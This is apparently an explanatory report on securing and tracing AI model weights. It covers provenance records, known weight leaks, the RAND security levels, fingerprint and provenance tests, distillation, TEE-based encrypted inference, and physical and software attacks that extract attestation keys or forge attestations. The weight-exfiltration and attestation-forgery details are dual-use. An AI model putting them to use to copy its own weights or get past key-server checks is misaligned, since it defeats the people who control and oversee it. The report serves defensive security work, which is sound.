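Provenance records become more useful once somebody knows what went wrong. Suppose a company runs 40 models and learns that one web archive contained poisoned documents. If its records list training data by hash, the company can find the six models that used the archive and the three that other teams fine-tuned from them, then withdraw or retrain all nine. Without records, it would have to suspect all 40. Google makes the same argument about flaws in training software: records would identify which models need retraining.

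The records have to be detailed enough for this search. At 1,700 tokens per document, a dataset of 260 billion tokens contains about 150 million documents, and a 32-byte hash for each would take up 5 gigabytes, less than the model itself. A developer that wants to keep its data private could arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, like the one behind a transparency log, and publish only the root. It could later prove to an investigator that the dataset included a particular document by supplying 28 hashes, which total less than a kilobyte. Publishing the root when training begins would also prevent the developer from secretly changing its dataset record after an incident.

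A signed record also makes it harder for a developer to deny what it said. If a developer signed a statement that a model was not trained on a certain dataset, and an employee or internal log later showed that it was, customers and courts would have the signed false statement. CoSAI goes too far when it suggests that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence, because a signed record of a careless process could be the best evidence against them.

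The most serious weakness is that a developer could train on an extra dataset and omit it from the record without leaving a visible gap. The published root would prove that the listed documents were in one dataset, but not that the developer used no others. Unless an outsider can inspect the training platform or repeat the run, whether the list is complete depends on the developer's honesty and its control over its own staff and machines.

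## Copied weights: leaks, expert assessments and tests of origin

Provenance records depend on the honesty of the people who sign them, and someone who has stolen a model's weights has good reason to lie. The thief can delete the developer's signature file, since the model runs without it, and then sign the weights under a new name or leave them unsigned.

Revocation and replacement, the remedies for a stolen signing key, don't stop a thief from using a copied model, because the thief controls the machines that run it. Releasing a better model makes the stolen one less valuable, but the copy still works as well as before. The thief may not need a data centre, because even a trillion-weight model fits in the memory of one server with eight 80-gigabyte processors if its weights are rounded to four bits.

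### Where a signature still matters

Requiring signatures can hinder a thief who needs someone else's cooperation. Suppose a thief wants to rent out a model stolen from Northlab, the fictional developer, through a commercial cloud service. The host might accept only signed models from publishers whose identity it has checked. The thief would then have to give a real name, pose as another company or find a less careful host. The host could also reject any file whose hash is on a list of stolen models, but this would stop only exact copies.

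A buyer who insists on Northlab's own signature can still end up with stolen weights, because an exact copy has the same valid signature. The signature identifies who made the files but not who is allowed to use them. To avoid this, the buyer would need a separate signed licence in the seller's name. The signature could even help the thief, because a criminal buyer can use it to confirm that the weights are genuine. A developer that never releases its weights can prevent this check by keeping the signed manifest private as well.

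None of this affects a government or criminal group that runs the model on its own machines for its own purposes.

### Leaks at Meta and Mistral

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the weights. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights stayed in circulation, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

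In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online, and some users speculated that the French company Mistral AI had leaked it on purpose. VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model. Because the copy was quantized, a signature on Mistral's original files would not have matched it. The watermark may have helped Mistral recognise the copy, but it could not help the company recover it.

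Mistral's customer had received the weights legitimately, and whoever leaked LLaMA probably had too. Both companies had shared these models fairly freely, so the leaks are poor evidence of how hard it would be for a determined intruder to steal a closely guarded model.

### No confirmed theft since

No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its weights in 2025 or 2026. The closest public case involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities led Anthropic to limit access to about 40 companies. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in April 2026 that an unauthorised group had been using the model continuously since its release. Anthropic said it was investigating reported access through an outside vendor. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Fortune, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at those companies probably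 had access.

Anthropic later described what seems to be the same episode. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets a program use a hosted model. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took any weights, so the contractors lost the model when Anthropic closed their access to its servers. If they had copied the weights, closing the route would only have prevented further copying.

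The lack of confirmed thefts is fairly good evidence that nobody has posted a leading company's current model on the open internet. People soon noticed the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, and a stronger model would attract more attention. The lack of confirmed thefts is much weaker evidence against secret theft. A thief who uses a stolen signing key has to put signed malware on other people's computers, where antivirus companies may find it. An intelligence agency that runs a copied model in its own building leaves no such trace, and the developer still has its original. A developer that discovered a theft might also keep quiet about it.

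### Five levels of security

The best-known guide to preventing such thefts is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute with long ties to national security work. They used published cases and interviews with experts to identify 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, one co-author's security company, they then estimated how feasible each would be for different classes of attacker. The report matches five security levels to five classes of attacker.

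| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
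| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

These levels rest on expert judgement. Nobody has counted how often attackers of each class succeed against each level, and there may be little data to collect for the highest levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 proposal that begins to turn level 5 into requirements for data centres, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known. It therefore claims only that a level 5 system "could plausibly" stop them.

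The RAND report mainly advises keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people reach them, and limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them. It also recommends working towards keeping weights encrypted in protected hardware while in use.

Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model because its weights are so large. A 10-gigabit connection can transfer a 2-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte per second, the same transfer takes 23 days, and somebody may notice it in that time. The thief could shorten this to about six days by first rounding the weights to four bits. A cap like this would not protect a 32-byte signing key, which could be sent in a fraction of a millisecond.

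A cap on outgoing bandwidth interferes with ordinary work, since the developer has to send weights to new data centres and make backups. Each exception for this work is a route an intruder might use. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it nevertheless announced bandwidth limits and a rule that certain kinds of access to weights need a second person's approval.

A thief might also settle for knowing how to build the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to training methods and design know-how, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation, which a bandwidth cap doesn't prevent.

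### Where developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with security reviews of the companies. A company at that level should be able to keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report.

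Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because an outsider can't count the copies of a model or inspect the list of people who can open it. But Anthropic's own risk report from August 2026, as Faisal relates, also described the company's security as inadequate for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It treated sophisticated insiders, and state hackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no other leading developer met that standard either.

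Anthropic's admission is better evidence than the anonymous rating, since a company about to sell its security to customers has little reason to understate it. The evidence on OpenAI is weaker because it is unclear what the reviewers could see, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account. After its key exposure in May 2026, OpenAI found no sign that the intruders had reached its intellectual property, so it may have protected its weights better than its keys.

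Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more to protect their models and should be required to. Neither company's rating comes from a published audit, so customers and governments cannot check it.

### Fingerprints that the owner plants

A developer that suspects another company of using its weights needs a way to test that company's model. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes between fingerprints, which come from a model's natural characteristics, and watermarks, which someone deliberately adds. Researchers also use "fingerprint" for some deliberate marks, such as secret responses that the owner trains into a model.

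A planted fingerprint of this kind is a harmless backdoor. The owner chooses some odd prompts and trains the model to give a particular answer to each. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the same prompts and counts the expected answers. Suppose there are ten prompts, and an unrelated model would give the expected answer to each once in a thousand tries. The chance of that model matching three or more would be about one in eight million.

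That calculation works only if the owner chose the prompts before seeing the suspect model. Otherwise, a dishonest owner could try millions of prompts and present the ten on which the two models happened to agree. The owner can rule this out by hashing the list of prompts and answers and getting a trusted timestamp for the hash when it releases its own model.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) point out in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* that planting an identifying mark requires the owner to alter the model before any theft, which may make it perform worse. They add that watermarks often do not survive ordinary customisation well and that most of these methods lack a proven error rate. A developer that planted no mark before the theft needs a different kind of test.

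### Comparing what two models write

Nikolić and colleagues developed a test that needs only the ability to send prompts to the models and read the answers. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour unchanged. To test whether model g came from model f:

1. Send both models the same T short random prompts, avoiding ones with an obvious continuation such as "To be or not to".
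2. Record the first token that each model produces, and calculate μ, the share of prompts on which they agree:

   μ = (number of matching tokens) / T

3. Do the same for g and each of several control models, which have similar abilities to f but are not ancestors of g.
4. Conclude that g came from f only if μ is higher than the agreement with every control, by more than chance would explain.

The last step produces a p-value for each control, which is the probability of seeing such a large gap if f were no closer to g than that control is. Making many comparisons raises the risk of a false alarm, so the researchers use the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With m controls, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

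Suppose g agrees with f on 48 per cent of prompts and with the closest control on 45 per cent. With 1,000 prompts, the p-value is about 0.09, too high to establish a connection. With 3,000 prompts and the same percentages, it falls to about 0.01, and the test classifies g as derived from f, provided g agrees much less often with the other controls. Using more prompts helps to detect models distantly related to f, but it also makes small coincidental similarities look significant.

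The researchers ran the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, in two collections. They did not specify a suspected parent, so every original model in the collection was a candidate. Precision is the share of positive results that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test identified.

| Prompts | Precision, 1–4 billion weights | Recall, 1–4 billion weights | Precision, under 1 billion | Recall, under 1 billion |
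|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89 per cent for the larger models and 82 per cent for the smaller ones. The researchers got similar accuracy from about 500 prompts by choosing ones on which the original models tended to disagree. Precision was close to 100 per cent when they named a suspected parent in advance.

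Even after customisation, derived models most closely resembled their true parent in 93 per cent of cases in the first collection and 89 per cent in the second. Heavier training could erase the resemblance, though it would also cost the thief more. The results depended heavily on the choice of controls, since two medical models, for example, can resemble each other simply because both are about medicine. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55 per cent for the larger models and below 10 per cent for the smaller ones.

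These figures would not hold in a search of a whole model hub. In the collection of smaller models, 383 of 531 were derived from others, whereas very few models on a hub may come from any one developer. If a test catches 80 per cent of derived models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, then among 1,000 models, ten of them derived from Northlab's, it would flag eight correctly and about 50 wrongly. A company should therefore treat a match from a broad search as a reason to investigate, and look for other evidence before accusing anyone.

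Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody had tried to defeat the test. A thief who knows about it might deliberately change the model's answers, a problem the researchers leave to later work. Their largest models, at 4 billion weights, were far smaller than those a state would most want to steal.

A newer test, *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026), is designed to get more information from each answer by changing each prompt slightly and comparing how the two models' responses shift. It consistently did better than earlier methods of its type on LeaFBench, a standard set of test cases. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses models with several ancestors, such as merged ones. Its method produces a short list of models that should include every true ancestor with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent.

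### Comparing the weights themselves

Anyone with both sets of weights can use much stronger tests. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the units in a layer of a model have no natural order. Swapping two units along with their connections does not change the model's answers. Similar units in two models trained from separate random weights should therefore end up in unrelated positions, while fine-tuning leaves units where they were.

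The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in matching positions. With only ten units, a perfect match would happen by chance about once in 3.6 million cases, and it is far less likely in real layers, which have thousands of units. Zhu and colleagues compared the 210 possible pairs among 21 models with the same design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, derived from Meta's Llama 2, had since been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2 itself. They also confirmed that Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2.

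A thief could defeat this version by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first works out which units correspond. It doesn't give exact probabilities, but it separated related from unrelated models in all their trials, even after they retrained whole layers from scratch. It could also trace individual layers of a smaller Llama model to the larger one that Meta cut down to make it.

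*FNF* (2026) describes another way to recognise a model after someone has added layers or changed its dimensions, by comparing its patterns of internal activity with the original's as both process the same text. However, the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) warns that methods based on internal activity may not reliably tell closely related models apart. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that tests designed for text models were much less reliable on models that also handle images or other media.

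A match does not show which model came first, and both could come from a third. The developer's signature can help show the order. If Northlab signed its model and recorded the signature in a transparency log in March, and the suspect model first appeared in September, the log entry is good evidence that Northlab had its model first. Northlab can record hashes of the weights without publishing the weights themselves.

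Tests of origin can support a lawsuit or help persuade a host to remove a model, but they cannot stop anyone from copying or using it. They also require access to the suspect model. If a thief offers it only as an online service, testers can examine its answers but not its weights. If the thief uses it privately, they can't examine either.

### Imitation without theft

Through distillation, a company can copy some of a rival model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the rival's answers to many prompts. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, accused Chinese companies of systematically doing this to American models, as Townsend reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). The warning concerned six companies and covered Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to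 eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In a threat report published the same month, Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the laboratories accused of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

Even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent distillation, because distillation uses the answers that the developer's service sends to customers. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each are roughly 4 gigabytes of text, a five-hundredth of the size of a 2-terabyte model. The developer can stop further collection by limiting how much each customer uses and closing suspicious accounts, but it cannot take back answers already saved.

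Distillation also complicates the tests of origin, because a distilled model may write like the original. A strong match between outputs therefore does not prove that anyone stole weights. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of weights can distinguish distillation from theft, because a distilled model that began from its own random weights counts as independent, while a fine-tuned copy does not. But the accuser would have to persuade the other company to hand over the suspect weights, or a court to order it.

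## Hardware attestation and encrypted weights

Tests of origin help a developer only after someone has taken its model. Encrypting the weights might prevent the theft. They are easy to encrypt in storage, but they normally have to be decrypted to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are not yet practical for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. The aim is therefore to confine the decrypted weights to a part of the machine that the machine's owner and administrators cannot inspect.

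A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps its memory encrypted and isolated even from the operating system. A hardware security module protects a signing key in a similar way, but a TEE can run ordinary programs and hold far more data. Intel and AMD build TEEs into their server processors. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Nvidia has offered similar protection in its graphics processors (GPUs) since the H100.

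A developer who sends secrets to a TEE on someone else's server needs evidence that the TEE is genuine and running the right program. The chip provides this in an attestation, a report signed with a key that the chip holds or derives from a secret built into it.

### From attestation to decryption key

Suppose Northlab, the fictional developer, wants to run its model on a cloud company's servers without giving the company the weights. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic would work roughly as follows:

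1. Northlab encrypts the weights with a random 32-byte key and puts the encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage. It gives the key to a key server.
2. The cloud company starts a loading program inside a TEE. The hardware computes a hash of the program, called its measurement.
3. The loading program creates a temporary key pair and keeps the secret half inside the TEE. The chip then signs an attestation.
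4. The key server checks the attestation's signature against the chip maker's certificates, compares the measurement with its list of approved programs, and checks that the chip's firmware is recent enough.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it to the program.
6. The program recovers the key inside the TEE and decrypts the weights there.

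In simplified form, the attestation is

A = Sign(attestation key, measurement ‖ firmware version ‖ temporary public key)

If the cloud company adds one line to the loading program to save the weights to disk, the measurement changes and the key server refuses the request. If the company instead submits a copy of an unmodified machine's attestation, it can't decrypt the key server's response, because only the unmodified machine has the secret half of the temporary key.

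Large models do most of their computing on GPUs, so the protection must cover them too. A GPU with its own TEE can issue an attestation and obtain the key directly. Alternatively, the main processor's TEE can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them before sending them to the GPU. If the GPU has no such features, the server can reserve it for the main processor's TEE, but the weights then travel between the two chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this arrangement as "not airtight".

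### Whom the developer must trust

Northlab no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators, but it has to trust the chip makers, the people who control the key server and the developers of the loading program.

The chip maker has to design the isolation correctly and keep its own signing keys secret. A system with an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU depends on both companies to do this. With Amazon's Nitro system, Amazon designs the hardware, issues the attestations and runs the cloud, so a developer who uses Nitro to keep weights from Amazon's staff still has to trust Amazon's engineering.

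The loading program can read the weights, and an attestation reports the program's measurement without showing whether the program leaks them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that every party be able to inspect its source code. They also suggest a reproducible build, so that each party can confirm the compiled program matches the source. The program is small enough to make this practical, and one version can serve many models. Publishing it would not expose any secrets, because it contains none.

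The choice of key server involves a compromise between convenience and security.

| Where the key server runs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's key service | Can have built-in support for checking attestations | The cloud company, or anyone who hijacks the developer's administrator account, could change the rules |
| The developer's own machine | The cloud company cannot change the rules | The developer has to build and secure it, and the TEE has to reach it over an outside network |
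| Inside a TEE | The key never leaves protected hardware | Hard to build, especially if the TEE has no permanent storage |

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels for weights effectively require a key server inside a TEE. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key server disconnected except when a machine needs to load the weights. An intruder could then request the key only during those short periods.

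### Protecting users' data, weights or both

The same hardware can protect a model's users as well as its developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as separate goals, and their design can serve either or both. To protect users' data, the user's device checks the attestation before sending a question encrypted so that only the TEE can read it. To protect the weights, the developer's key server checks the attestation.

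The best-known systems in use are designed mainly to protect users' data, not model weights. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone sends data only to servers whose attested software appears in a public transparency log, so Apple can't secretly send one user's requests to a modified server. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in 2025, and Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI features in WhatsApp, have the same aim.

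The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that a company could encrypt its weights so that only the private cloud can decrypt them. Stealing the weights from that cloud would then require breaking the same protections that guard users' questions. The company would have a commercial reason to maintain those protections, since any failure would also expose its customers.

### A stolen attestation key

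Attestation relies on signing keys, so it is also vulnerable to key theft. A thief who has the attestation key from one genuine chip can sign a report that lists any measurement and includes the thief's own temporary public key. Unless the key server makes further checks, it will send the key that decrypts the weights to an unprotected computer.

The theft could also be quick. Developers may guard encrypted weights less strictly because they assume nobody can read them, so a thief may already have copied the files. Only the key then has to leave the protected system, and it is too small for a limit on outgoing data to stop it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that thieves may store encrypted weights for years until they find a way to decrypt them. Changing the key later does not protect files they have already copied.

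Intel's attestations use the P-256 curve. If the suspicions about that curve are correct and a practical attack exists, an attacker could forge Intel attestations without stealing a key or getting physical access to a server. Intel would have to change its chips' signing method and issue new certificates for all of them.

### Small boards in the memory slot

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between a server's memory and its slot. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. A group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University created WireTap, which SC Media covered in *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's extension of WireTap to newer machines. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester,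 Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a fourth attack in September 2026. In the table, DDR4 and DDR5 are the older and newer types of server memory.

| Attack | Products | Cost of parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP (DDR4) | Under €50 | Read protected data |
| WireTap | Intel SGX (DDR4) | Second-hand parts, price not given | Extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes |
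| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP (DDR5) | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys on Intel, and other secret keys on AMD |
| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP (DDR5) | $159 | Got an Intel TDX system to issue a false attestation |

Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Besides this equipment, TEE.fail requires control of the server's operating system, according to a description quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). DDRop requires similar control and one brief visit to fit the board, after which the attacker can do everything in software.

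TEE.fail is the most direct warning for encrypted weights. The researchers extracted a key from an Intel machine that had the latest updates and Intel's fully trusted status, so checking firmware versions would not have excluded it. They could use the key to sign attestations for programs running outside any TEE. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running GPU work with no protection, by presenting a genuine attestation from another computer's GPU. They did not need an Nvidia signing key for this, because the systems they tested did not verify that the processor and the GPU were in the same machine. A key server that also skipped this check would have given them the key to a model's encrypted weights.

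On AMD processors, Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but they did not report extracting the chip's attestation key. Those signing keys compromise one customer's software, whereas an attestation key lets a thief impersonate protected machines.

The DDRop attack succeeded without the attestation key leaving its hardware, as happens when attackers misuse a hardware security module. The researchers changed the recorded measurement of their own malicious virtual machine to that of a legitimate one, and the Intel system then issued a valid attestation for it. In a second test, they read the memory of another customer's virtual machine without changing its attestation status. Intel's stronger memory-protection setting would stop the second attack but not the forged measurement.

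The weakness comes partly from making TEEs large enough for serious work. Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, had stronger memory encryption but supported only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some of that protection so the server version could support up to a terabyte. Even a small language model of 14 gigabytes would not fit in the earlier version, so protecting model weights with SGX requires the weaker server version.

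### The chip makers' replies

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation and refers to a technical paper in which AMD had excluded physical attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

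Both companies can rightly say they never promised this protection. But many customers use TEEs to keep data from the company that runs the server, and that company can open the server at any time. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders as other ways an attacker might get access.

RAND's two highest security levels for model weights call for TEEs with protection against physical attacks, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note. Intel and AMD expressly decline to promise that protection, so a developer at those levels has to supply it with guards, cameras and control over who touches the machines. Large cloud companies do this well, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), but a remote customer cannot tell from an attestation whether a server is in one of their buildings or on an attacker's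 premises.

### Attacks without physical access

*Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that works entirely through software, so guards do not help against it. The attack requires control of the hypervisor, the software that runs a server's virtual machines. An attacker with that control can read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestations. A cloud company's administrators have this control, as would an intruder who took over their systems.

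The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers Mior and SKYFALL, two attacks on the same AMD technology. *SKYFALL* reports that privileged software could recover data from protected virtual machines. AMD assigned the flaw a vulnerability number, CVE-2026-40671. Unlike Mior, the SKYFALL attack does not forge attestations.

SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent these attacks, so AMD cannot dismiss them as it did TEE.fail. Chip makers can often fix this kind of flaw with new firmware, provided that key servers then stop trusting machines that still run the old version.

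### Refusing outdated firmware

When Intel fixes a flaw in the firmware behind its TEEs, it starts a process called Trusted Computing Base Recovery. Server operators install the update, and attestations then show which operators have done so, according to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*. A key server can refuse any machine that is still out of date.

A machine with compromised firmware might lie about its version. AMD tries to prevent this by giving each firmware version a different attestation key, a design explained by Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. Each chip contains a secret root value, S₂₅₅, and computes a chain of further values by repeated hashing:

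S₂₅₄ = H(S₂₅₅), S₂₅₃ = H(S₂₅₄), and so on down to S₀.

The attestation key for version i comes from Sᵢ. Suppose version 7 has a flaw and version 8 fixes it. An attacker who takes over version 7 can get its key and work out the keys for versions 6, 5 and lower by hashing. To get the key for version 8, the attacker would have to reverse the hash function, which is infeasible. A key server that requires version 8 is therefore safe from forgeries made with version 7. Real chips have separate version numbers for several layers of firmware, but the principle is the same.

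The design fails if someone obtains S₂₅₅, because every other value is derived from it. Shen and Qin obtained it using only software on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. An attacker needs full control of the server and the ability to replace its firmware with an old, vulnerable version. With S₂₅₅, the attacker can forge attestations for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released.

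AMD replied that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This is a weak answer, because AMD introduced the chain of keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger new versions, and Shen and Qin showed that such a flaw does endanger them on these chips. They did not demonstrate the attack on later generations. As a precaution, a key server could refuse all Milan processors, but this would shut out every honest operator that still uses them.

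### Withdrawing trust from one chip

If someone extracts one chip's attestation key, requiring newer firmware may not help, since the machine in the TEE.fail experiment was already up to date. The chip maker can instead revoke that chip's certificate. This disables only one server because each chip has its own key, whereas revoking a software publisher's certificate may affect many legitimate programs.

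Withdrawal also avoids other problems of code signing. A key server requires a fresh attestation each time a machine requests the key, so old signatures don't need to stay valid and the chip maker doesn't have to choose an effective revocation date. The developer can run the check itself and has a strong reason to refuse a suspect machine, whereas the check on signed malware depends on the victim's computer.

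If Northlab raises the minimum firmware version before the cloud company has updated its servers, those servers will be refused after their next restart and can't load the model. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, who studied past failures of Intel's SGX, advise developers to plan for the next recovery and call for faster, automatic updates.

The larger difficulty is detecting that a key has been stolen. KU Leuven researchers say Battering RAM leaves no trace, and a thief who uses an extracted key sparingly may never attract attention. By the time anyone revokes the chip's certificate, the key server may already have released the weights' decryption key to the thief.

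### Knowing where a machine is

If a key server accepts any genuine Intel chip, a thief can buy a suitable server, take as long as needed to extract its key, and use that key to request the weights. The thief would have to gain access to one of Northlab's rented servers if the key server accepted only the chips in those machines.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a standard way to do this. The organisation that guards a server signs a certificate containing the chip's unique number, and a verifier checks that this number matches the one in the chip maker's evidence. A key stolen from another chip fails this check because the chip maker's certificate ties it to a different number. In Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can also publish its own revocation list, which is faster than reporting a compromised chip to the manufacturer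 and waiting for it to act.

Intel is developing a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner, described in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026). AMD lets cloud companies use attestation keys that identify them as the operator. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations, and its members vote on additions.

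These schemes rely on trust in the people who guard the machine instead of trust in its hardware, so a dishonest technician at an approved data centre would pass every check. A certificate from a cloud company shows that the company claims to guard the machine, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach machines in the organisation's own care.

Location matters for users' data too. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could redirect a connection that includes an attestation to a compromised machine without the user noticing. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing. Sakurai argues that, with a well-designed connection,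 the attack becomes dangerous only if the attacker has physical access to one of the machines, so checking who manages the machine would also help.

### What remains exposed

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is free of bugs. A bug in how the approved loading program reads a user's input could let an attacker take control inside the TEE, where the weights are decrypted. The measurement would still match, because the hardware took it when the program was loaded. A program with fewer features and outside components is likely to contain fewer such bugs.

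After developers fix a bug, they have to remove the old version's measurement from the key server's list of accepted measurements. Otherwise an attacker can run the old version, which the key server still accepts, and exploit the bug, as BlackLotus did with old bootloaders. Blocking the old version is much easier here than it was with BlackLotus because the developer can change one list on one server.

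That convenience is also a danger, because anyone who can edit the list of approved programs can approve one that copies the weights, without attacking a chip or forging an attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an intruder with a developer's cloud administrator account could find the encrypted weights in storage and get permission to decrypt them with a simple policy change. Requiring two people to approve each change would make this harder. So would writing the rules into a key server that runs in a TEE, since altering the rules would change the server's measurement.

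Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design also protects the weights only after training has finished. Before that, the weights normally exist unencrypted, along with any backups and intermediate versions, and a thief who takes one of those copies can bypass the key server. The developer could destroy the unencrypted copies after encrypting the model, but would then lose the model if it lost the key. It could also train inside TEEs from the start, which would keep even its own staff from reading the weights. Researchers would then have to examine or alter the model inside a TEE as well.

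Large developers also use several kinds of chip, which don't all offer the same protection. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) reports that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's own AI chips as well as Nvidia's GPUs, and that Google's chips did not yet support confidential computing when the article was published. If a developer loads its weights unprotected at even one site, a thief can steal them there, however well they are encrypted elsewhere.

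## Signed identities for AI agents

An attestation can help a developer decide whether to send its model weights to a program. Once the model runs as an agent, other people must decide whether to deal with it, often knowing very little about who sent it. Operators of automated programs have traditionally put a name in the user-agent string, a line of text in each web request that anyone can fake. A website can also compare the sender's internet address with a list from the operator, but Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) notes that somebody has to keep that list current.

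Signatures can replace an agent's unverified name. What they prove depends on which of four questions the website's operator is asking, and the term "agent provenance" tends to obscure the differences between these questions.

| Question | Scheme that can answer it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which company operates the agent? | Web Bot Auth, or a signed agent card in the A2A protocol | A thief with the company's key passes too |
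| For which user does it act? | A delegation token | It records an earlier permission, not what the user wants now |
| Which model and instructions does it run? | None in general use; hardware attestation could cover part of this | The operator can name a model, but others have to take its word |
| Was a given action the agent's own? | None; investigators need the operator's logs | A thief, an employee or a misleading web page may be behind the action |

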